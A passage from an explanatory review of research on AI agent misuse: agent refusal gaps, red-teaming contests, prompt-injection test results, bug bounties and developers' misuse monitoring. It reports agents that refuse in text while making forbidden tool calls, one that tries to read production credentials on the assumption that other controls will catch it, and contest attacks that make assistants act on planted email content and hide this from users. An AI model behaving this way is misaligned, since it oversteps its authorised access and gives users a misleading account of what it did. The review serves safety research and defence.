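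The format of the specifications mattered more than their meaning. Developers usually write them as structured data, with brackets, field names and data types. When the researchers rewrote them as plain text, the value for Llama recovered to 0.885. When they kept the structure but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, it reached only 0.776. Pan and colleagues think training in tool use may teach a model to associate the structured format with taking action.

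They also tested cause and effect directly by altering the model's internal numbers to counteract the change that the format produced. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5% with the input unchanged. Doubling the strength of the intervention made 77.5% of the outputs unusable, so the method is useful for testing the explanation but not as a practical safeguard.

The studies by Kumar and by Chiang seem to conflict with this, since tools alone had little effect in either one. Differences between the models tested may explain the conflict. Kumar and colleagues tested mostly large commercial models and inferred from their results that developers had already trained them to refuse when tools were present. Such training could remove the effect of the format without removing the other causes. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies ran all three sets of tests on the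 same model.

### Willing agents and capable agents

When Chiang and colleagues moved their agent from imitation websites to real ones, clear refusals fell from 16 to 3 in 30 runs. The agent also completed the harmful task in only 1 run, down from 10, because it struggled with the more complicated pages. The imitation sites had made it look both more cautious and more competent than it was. Its difficulty with real sites limited the damage it could do, but a developer could not count on that lasting, since newer agents are much better at using websites.

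*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that separates refusal from incompetence. It contains 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, with variants that bring the total to 440. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight simulated tools and is scored with a checklist that allows partial credit. Each also has a harmless counterpart. For example, one malicious task is to order a forged passport, and its counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate. An agent that does badly on the malicious version is probably refusing if it does well on the harmless one, but it may just be incompetent if it does badly on both.

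Andriushchenko and colleagues found that leading models complied with many of the malicious requests without a jailbreak. A simple jailbreak written for chatbots also worked on agents after minor changes, and the jailbroken agents could still carry out the tasks coherently. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) concludes more broadly, from other work including the studies by Kumar and Chiang, that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once the model has tools, memory and autonomy.

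AgentHarm does not include a matching set of chat requests, so a high score alone cannot show that acting as an agent made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The model may refuse very little in any setting. The tasks are also fairly easy, and the simulated tools make them easier. A model that completes all of them has complied with harmful requests, but it may still be unable to help much with a difficult crime.

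### A remedy that checks requests in plain text

Pan and colleagues used AgentHarm to test SafeKeep, a safeguard based on their finding about format. Before the agent acts, SafeKeep prompts the same model to check whether the request is unsafe, with the tools described in plain text. If the request passes, the agent proceeds with the original tool specifications. If it fails, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with a refusal. A developer can add SafeKeep to a commercial model without retraining it.

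Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%. To find out how much of the increase came from the plain text, the researchers also ran the same check while keeping the structured format.

| Model | Harmful requests refused without a check | With a check in the original format | With a check in plain text (SafeKeep) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
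| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |

The change of format accounts for nearly all of Llama's improvement, but most of the improvement in the two commercial models came from simply asking the question. GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer harmful requests with plain text than with the original format. The paper's average of four models hides this difference. The paper's explanation therefore looks strong for small open models but uncertain for the commercial ones, whose internal workings the researchers could not examine.

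SafeKeep did interfere less with honest users on GPT-5.4-mini. The paper reports refusals and overall accuracy for a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If a harmful request counts as correct only when the agent refuses it, these figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini handled about 87% of harmless requests correctly with SafeKeep and about 57% with the other check.

SafeKeep also made agents worse at handling harmless requests. Averaged over the four models, agents handled about 98% of these requests correctly without a safeguard and about 89% with SafeKeep. The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the harmless requests in the test deliberately resemble the harmful ones. It could still be too large for a company whose customers do legitimate work in sensitive fields, such as security testing.

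### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Some of the browser agents that Kumar and colleagues studied apologised, said they could not help, and then carried on with the task. Chiang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in 7 of their 30 runs on real websites. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) set out to measure this kind of inconsistency in *Mind the GAP*.

The researchers tested six models in six simulated workplaces: a pharmaceutical company, a finance firm, an education provider, an employer, a law practice and a computer infrastructure team. Each workplace had seven scenarios in which a user sought data that the agent should not retrieve. The user tried a known jailbreak technique in five of these and simply asked in the other two. Each workplace also had two control scenarios with legitimate requests. The researchers varied the standing instructions, whether the user named the tool,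 and whether software monitored or blocked forbidden tool calls. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of which involved forbidden requests.

The standing instructions came in three versions. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety version also told it to check whether an action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of going ahead. The third version encouraged the model to call tools early and often. This table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

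| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Changing the wording of the instructions shifted Claude's result by 21 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 57. Developers often do not control these instructions, because companies that build products on their models write their own. A model that passes a safety test with one set of instructions may do much worse in a product that uses different ones.

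The differences between models are less informative than they look because a model that calls no tools cannot make a forbidden call, and Claude called none in 74% of its neutral runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek improved when encouraged to use tools because, for unclear reasons, it then used them less.

Cartagena and Teixeira call a run a GAP when the model attempts a forbidden tool call but refuses in its final text and reveals no personal data there. With safety instructions, 219 of the roughly 4,500 relevant runs across the six models, or about 5%, were GAPs. They were much more common when the instructions encouraged tool use. Under those instructions, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) in which it refused in its final text, compared with 7% for Claude.

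Because the final text comes after the tool calls, some of these models may have looked up the data, recognised the problem and declined to pass it on. That would be more a late refusal than a contradiction. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, but argue that the call is already a violation because it reaches the database whatever the model writes afterwards. Their argument is reasonable for patient records, but weaker for a model that opens a file to find out whether the user may see it. The scoring considered which data the model had requested only in the pharmaceutical and infrastructure scenarios. In the other four workplaces, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden. These included the legal scenarios, which produced 108 of the 219 cases.

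The study also has no chat-only condition. It compares an agent's text with the same agent's tool calls, so it cannot show that these models would have refused the requests as chatbots. The title's claim that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls is therefore somewhat stronger than the design supports. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models may produce text and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training mostly affects the text. Their results complicate this idea, because a few sentences of safety instructions greatly reduced forbidden calls in every model.

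The researchers also found that blocking forbidden calls did not make the models attempt fewer of them. Runs with and without blocking differed by at most 4.5 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. The measure was also poorly suited to detecting deterrence, because a model learned about the blocking only when the software rejected a call, and by then the run already counted as a violation. Even if every model had stopped after its first rejection, the test would have shown almost no effect. A better test would count further attempts after a rejection, which the researchers leave for future work.

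Blocking did protect the data. With neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal information fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

In one run, Claude identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it and listed reasons not to cooperate in its written reasoning. It then concluded that the tools' own access controls could determine whether the user had permission, and tried to read four sets of production credentials. The software blocked the calls in that run, but nothing would have blocked them in the runs without enforcement. If a model is less careful because it relies on another layer to catch mistakes, the layers no longer fail independently, which weakens defence in depth.

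### Harmful results from harmless-looking calls

All of these experiments begin with a request that a careful reader could recognise as forbidden. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested sequences of tool calls in which every step except the last looks innocent on its own. In one example, a series of ordinary file-tidying requests destroys the only copy of an important document. The attacker is someone with direct access to the agent, such as an insider or a person using a stolen account.

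The attacks succeeded against eight agents at an average rate of 91.2% in 483 simulated cases. The agents used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, and the attacker had advantages that an outsider would usually lack, including full knowledge of the tools and data. In a smaller test with real tools and a less informed attacker, the attacks succeeded on 35.5% of 32 tasks (about eleven), compared with 12.5% (four) when the attacker had not prepared a chain of steps in advance.

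Even in the simulations, the chain was responsible for only part of the success. In the 390 cases the researchers compared, requesting the final step without the earlier ones worked 72.8% of the time, while the full sequence worked 95.1% of the time. The researchers gave each agent a record of the earlier steps instead of having it carry them out, so the test does not measure how often agents would have objected during those steps. GPT-4.1 planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked, which makes the exact rates less reliable.

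Li and colleagues then tried instructions that told a GPT-4.1 agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation. The success rate on the attacker's first attempt fell from 87.4% to 58.6%. After two more attempts it rose to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% with no defence. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks worked better, but the success rate after three attempts was still 78.1%. A developer who tested only the first attempt would have picked the weaker defence and greatly overestimated how well it worked.

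The study did not test monitoring systems outside the model that track file changes or review action logs. These might do better, because they could detect the loss of a document's last copy without having to assess anyone's intentions.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

These experiments do not show whether the gap has narrowed in the frontier models of late 2026. The most recent direct comparison of chat and agent formats, by Pan and colleagues, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The same study tested newer commercial models only as agents. Without an added safeguard, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini refused about 40% of AgentHarm's malicious requests, which suggests that agents' refusals were still unreliable in some 2026 products. However, both are smaller models, and the study did not measure their refusal rates in chat, so the difference between the two formats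 is unknown.

The BrowserART results give some reason to think that developers can keep the gap small, since Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B refused most direct requests in the browser in 2024. To show that the gap is small for a current model, its developer would have to publish refusal rates for matched requests in both settings, along with the standing instructions it used. A system card that gives only the refusal rate for agents would not be enough, because the model could be equally strict in both settings or much stricter in chat.

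## Red teaming, attack competitions and bug bounties

A fixed set of test requests, like those in the paired experiments on chatbots and agents, only finds failures that its designers thought to look for. Red teamers can change their approach when an attack fails, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, and pursue harms that nobody has listed.

### How red teamers work

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the team starts with the damage a product could do, given its abilities and where people will use it, then works backwards to how someone could cause it. The same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' medical records, and the team would worry much more about the medical product.

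Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast red teaming with benchmarking, which makes it easy to compare models but measures only harms that somebody has already defined. As models became more persuasive, for example, the red team wondered what a scammer could do with one. They jailbroke a model, connected it to speech software and built a working demonstration of a system that could scam a victim through spoken conversation. A benchmark of written answers would not have shown that a machine could run the whole call.

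Red teamers test a chatbot for misuse mostly by playing the user. They try to get text that the product should withhold, and then a person or another model judges the response. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could judge simple matters such as hate speech, but that human experts were needed to judge responses about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model they tested, by only 7.7% on average, compared with 33.1% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The Opus result casts doubt on the assumption, made in some threat models, that a jailbreak leaves a model less able to help.

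When testing an agent, red teamers often play an outsider instead. They plant hostile content where the agent will read it, give the agent an ordinary task, and check what it did. Software can do much of the checking, because outcomes like whether a payment went to the wrong account are clear-cut. The agent's final message is poor evidence by itself, since an agent can carry out a harmful action and then report that everything went well.

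Microsoft's team found some weaknesses outside the model. One video-processing product used an outdated component with a well-known type of flaw, which could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a file. Testers who only typed messages to the model would have missed it. The team also found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, so a threat model that assumes an expert attacker may underestimate how many people could succeed.

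### Two public contests

A company's red team is small and knows the product well. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has instead invited the public to attack many developers' models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest.

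| | 2025 contest | Successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Who the attacker is | A user or an outsider | An outsider |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | Usually, the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

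In the 2025 contest, participants broke every model in every scenario. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks through planted content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks by the user. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but a gap that wide is good evidence that developers had prepared their agents less well for attacks through planted content than for direct attacks by users.

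The successor covered only planted content and also required attacks to be concealed. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked whether the assistant had done so, and a model scored the summary for signs that anything had gone wrong.

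The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger sending an email would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

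The rates also depend on what the organisers count as an attempt, so two developers' attack success rates can't be compared without checking the denominators. Participants in the successor could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submissions did. The 2025 contest had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but the published overall rate is 12.7%, apparently because it is calculated per user session instead of per attempt.

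Contests like these are good at finding new attacks but poor at finding new threats, because the organisers decide in advance what harm the participants must cause. They can still reveal weaknesses that models share, which a list of harms would not. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. This suggests that if a developer uses one company's model to monitor another's, the two often won't fail independently.

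### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks makes it look stronger than it is. If a filter blocks 95 of the 100 attacks in a test, its measured failure rate is 5%. But an attacker who finds out which five get through will use only those, and the filter will then fail nearly every time. Developers may also have adjusted the defence until it stopped that particular set.

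Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, describes a test of its browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. New safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, they cut it from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran these tests in a non-default mode where the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Willison nevertheless called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate".

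In November 2025, Anthropic published results from tests against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards at the August launch | Improved safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

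The August safeguards roughly halved the attack success rate in the original test. Against the adaptive attacker, they reduced it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4 and hardly at all for Opus 4.5. The two tests differed in other ways, so the attacker's ability to adapt may not explain the whole difference. But a customer who relied on the August figures would probably have overestimated the protection. The improved safeguards did much better, but the percentages are shares of individual attacks, so 1.4% is not the chance that at least one of an attacker's 100 attempts succeeds.

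OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained through trial and error to attack the agent in its web browser, Atlas. Before settling on an attack, the model could send a draft to a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft. Real attackers never see the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI hoped this advantage would let it find weaknesses before they did.

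In OpenAI's published example, a user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

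Anthropic had written a month earlier that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. This conflicts with OpenAI's experience less than it seems to. OpenAI's attacker had privileged information and a lot of computing power, and although it found some strategies that people missed, people may also find others that it missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation mainly to test more broadly, and still rely on people to decide which risks deserve attention.

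### The newest system-card results

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. It reports the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
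| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where its rate at 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, so these results describe an older model.

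The results are impressive, but they come from a fixed set of attacks that people had written against other models. Anthropic reports only on models that the contestants had not targeted, because attacks tailored to a model would make it look worse than the rest. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would do against people who spent weeks attacking it specifically. In the earlier contest, none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, also worked on Opus 4.5, whereas attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked against every other model at least 44% of the time. Gray Swan reduced this problem by choosing attacks that transferred well, but could not remove it.

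Test results also become outdated. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The same model's rate was 4.8% in the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Some of the increase may come from other changes in the test, since Anthropic now lets an older model answer when its classifiers block a request.

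The Decoder's headline refers to another result, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent would face, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers choose their attacks deliberately, so the uncertainty is larger.

A low success rate for prompt injection is also weak evidence of how a model responds to malicious users. The September card includes 112 harmful computer tasks that a user requested directly, such as unauthorised surveillance. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of them.

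### Repeated exposure

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after only 69 attempts. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, reaching 50% takes about 693 attempts, ten times as many, which is a lot of extra work for a person typing into a chat window but little for a program.

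Real attack attempts are rarely independent, because the same wording sent to the same model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, and some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Readers can compare the published results with those expected if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
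| Fable 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from a February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Safeguards lowered the final rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. This variation explains why the formula predicts success rates that are too high. Suppose an agent follows planted instructions 2% of the time in half of its tasks and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts against a randomly chosen task would succeed at least once only about 43% of the time, because half of the tasks are safe no matter how often the attacker tries.

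The formula's predictions can also be too low, because people learn from their failures. In the successor contest, successes generally rose in proportion to attempts, but against some models they rose faster for a while, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

Repeated exposure is more dangerous for an agent than for a chatbot. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has to send every attempt through an account, which the developer can monitor and ban. An agent that browses for its user encounters content planted by attackers during ordinary work. If it reads 300 pages a day and one in a thousand is hostile, it will encounter about 110 hostile pages in a year. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack on that user during the year is about 67%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is about 10%.

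A developer with 10,000 such users should expect about 1,100 successful attacks a year, or about three a day, even at the lower rate. This average holds whether or not the attacks succeed independently of one another, but without independence many could succeed at once. If every user has the same model, an email that deceives one assistant may deceive thousands on the same morning. Anthropic notes in its September card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. A company that can handle three hijacked agents a day might be unable to handle a thousand at once.

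### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Software companies have run them for decades, but they are an imperfect fit for AI misuse.

OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023 and excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, saying these were not separate bugs that engineers could fix directly. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. Under an AI bounty announced in October 2025, Google pays people who show that an attacker could make a product leak data or take a harmful action. Google directs complaints about harmful content to the product's ordinary feedback channel.

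The newest programmes concentrate on agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty run by Gray Swan and sponsored by several developers, including Beam's maker, Reflection. The bounty covers indirect prompt injection against agents in the scaffolds customers use. Anthropic has also included a live bug bounty in its prompt injection tests.

These rules show which problems companies think they can verify and repair. If a researcher makes an agent send a file to a stranger, the company can reproduce the attack and see how serious it is. Harmful text is harder to assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same request may not produce it twice, and that people disagree about what is harmful. A company that paid for every offensive answer would also receive an enormous number of reports. Excluding such answers is reasonable if the company looks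 for those harms some other way.

Nearly all of these programmes leave out the criminal with the fake login page. He is the agent's user, so his request is not a prompt injection. If the agent agrees to help, he has not used a jailbreak either, and a jailbreak that worked only for phishing would not count as universal. Bounties therefore miss much of the same misuse as STRIDE. They reward people for making a product behave in ways its owner did not intend, which much ordinary misuse does not require.

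### Is red teaming for show?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the research literature and recent industry cases. They concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They thought companies might well use it effectively behind closed doors, but found significant questions about what the term means and what part red teaming can play in regulation.

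Several companies have since described fixes prompted by such tests. Microsoft updated the faulty component in its video product and isolated it from the network. It also put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair before release. In its August 2025 tests, Anthropic found that an email posing as a security notice could get Claude to delete a user's messages, and its new safeguards stopped that attack. OpenAI released its new Atlas agent to every user.

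However, the companies chose to publicise these repairs, which don't show how many findings were left unfixed. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams have to fix them. A repair may also stop one attack without removing the weakness behind it. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept this. They think no amount of engineering will make a system completely secure, so they describe the aim as making attacks cost more than they are worth.

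The charge of theatre is harder to dismiss when applied to how companies present their results. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, its summary said that the model had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be true, because a system card contains several injection tests and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. The analysis found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic did publish the unfavourable results, but a customer who read only the summary could easily have missed them.

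## What developers have observed of misuse in deployed products

Red teaming can show that an attack works, but not whether anyone will use it. Developers have to learn that by watching how people use a product after its release and comparing this with what they expected.

### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3

OpenAI could make this comparison early because it began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a text-generating model, in June 2020. It had focused particularly on influence operations, which are covert attempts to manipulate public opinion, and had worked with experts to demonstrate the threat. It designed its first guidelines and detection systems around risks such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its coding model.

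OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 in a wide range of ways, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI says it either had not anticipated such uses or had not expected them to be so common, but does not specify which was true of each. Because spam is such an old problem, OpenAI more likely underestimated it than overlooked it. Either way, OpenAI was slower to act on misuse that its policies did not clearly cover.

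OpenAI expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, because earlier influence operations had employed people to do so. It therefore limited how much text the model could produce at once. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies, and the company came to believe that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

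Later evidence fits that revised view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that sometimes used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. X and Telegram accounts that appeared to belong to people in different parts of the world then posted the comments. So OpenAI was right to expect influence operations, but its first safeguard restricted a kind of text that these operations did not need.

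### Google DeepMind's study of reported cases

OpenAI could only observe its own customers. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has a wider scope, covering 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The cases involved tools for generating text, images, audio and video. The researchers, all at Google and half of them at Google DeepMind, sorted the cases by what people did and what they apparently wanted.

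| Goal | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influencing opinion | 27% | Fake recordings of politicians |
| Making money | 21% | Mass-produced books, or sexual images of celebrities for sale |
| Scams and fraud | 18% | A cloned voice of a relative or colleague |
| Research | 15% | Demonstrations of weaknesses in AI systems |
| Harassment | 6% | Fake nude images of high school students |
| Cyberattacks | 1% | Personalised attacks on a target |

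The paper describes these as shares of cases, but the underlying counts add up to 249. The counts apparently include a case once for each tactic, so a case that combined a fake persona with mass posting would appear twice. The order of the goals is probably still about right.

Nearly nine in ten recorded cases of misuse exploited what the tools were built to do. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, and almost all of those were research demonstrations. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world examples: a tool that let artists sabotage models trained on their pictures, and a chatbot that gave uncensored answers. Most misuse needed little technical skill. In one case, fraudsters impersonated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million.

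Some of the cases did not violate the tools' terms of service. Political campaigns used AI to improve a candidate's image without disclosing it, and activists recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings, sometimes without consent. A developer that relied on its usage policy to list threats would have missed these uses, though people disagree about whether all of them are misuse.

The researchers acknowledge that press reports are a biased sample. Journalists cover fake recordings of politicians, but they rarely learn when a criminal uses a chatbot to repair malware. The 1% figure for cyberattacks is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals used AI for them. The study also ended before agents were in wide use.

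### How developers detect misuse

Developers can see much of the misuse that journalists cannot, but they have to find it among millions of ordinary conversations. They usually start with classifiers that examine one exchange at a time.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) tested Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic. A Claude model rated conversations for signs of concerning behaviour, and the researchers looked for subjects on which its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain personal details. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated the Claude model's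 ratings as correct, so the model may have been wrong in some of these cases. Claude may also have refused some of the requests in the original conversations that the classifiers missed.

A better classifier would still have trouble with misuse that looks harmless in each single exchange. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference becomes visible only over many requests.

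Clio, the system that gives the paper its name, looks for patterns across many users. A model first describes each conversation's topic. Clio converts these descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together. A model gives each group a title and summary, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test with 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

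Anthropic's Clio system revealed two patterns of misuse that nobody had specified in advance. In the first, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. In the second, accounts were reselling access to Claude.

The method is much less useful for rare dangers, because one person planning something terrible does not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent, because it depends on what users reveal and excludes some organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

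*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a method that usually examines one account at a time. Anthropic introduced the method for its computer use tool, which launched in October 2024. A model summarizes each exchange, which may include many screenshots, in a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single input, and the model uses them to write a report on the account's overall activity. The report cites particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can check them before taking action.

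The model receives a list of harms to look for and instructions to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although the list did not specifically cover such attempts. Reviewers judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough for deciding whether a use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The reports on whole accounts are harder to check because they draw broader inferences.

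Apart from activity by known red teamers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues had found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic had correctly identified spam as a risk before launch. During the 2024 US election, its staff watched for disinformation and candidate impersonation, among other dangers, but most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy prohibited at the time.

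Automated systems produce leads that human investigators have to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a meaningful share of threat activity consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. Investigators therefore look at who is behind an account. In one case, the email address on a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another, people claiming to work for a Hong Kong consulting company wrote their requests in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Some users identify themselves, like the worker in a Cambodian scam centre who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

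### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. From summaries of each account's activity, they extracted 13,873 observations and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against computer systems. A separate catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, covers attacks on AI. The accounts used 482 techniques and sub-techniques from all 14 ATT&CK categories.

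| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving from one compromised machine to others | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average ARiES risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that difference may arise because the score counts observed or potential impact, which is more likely to be high when someone is already inside a victim's network.

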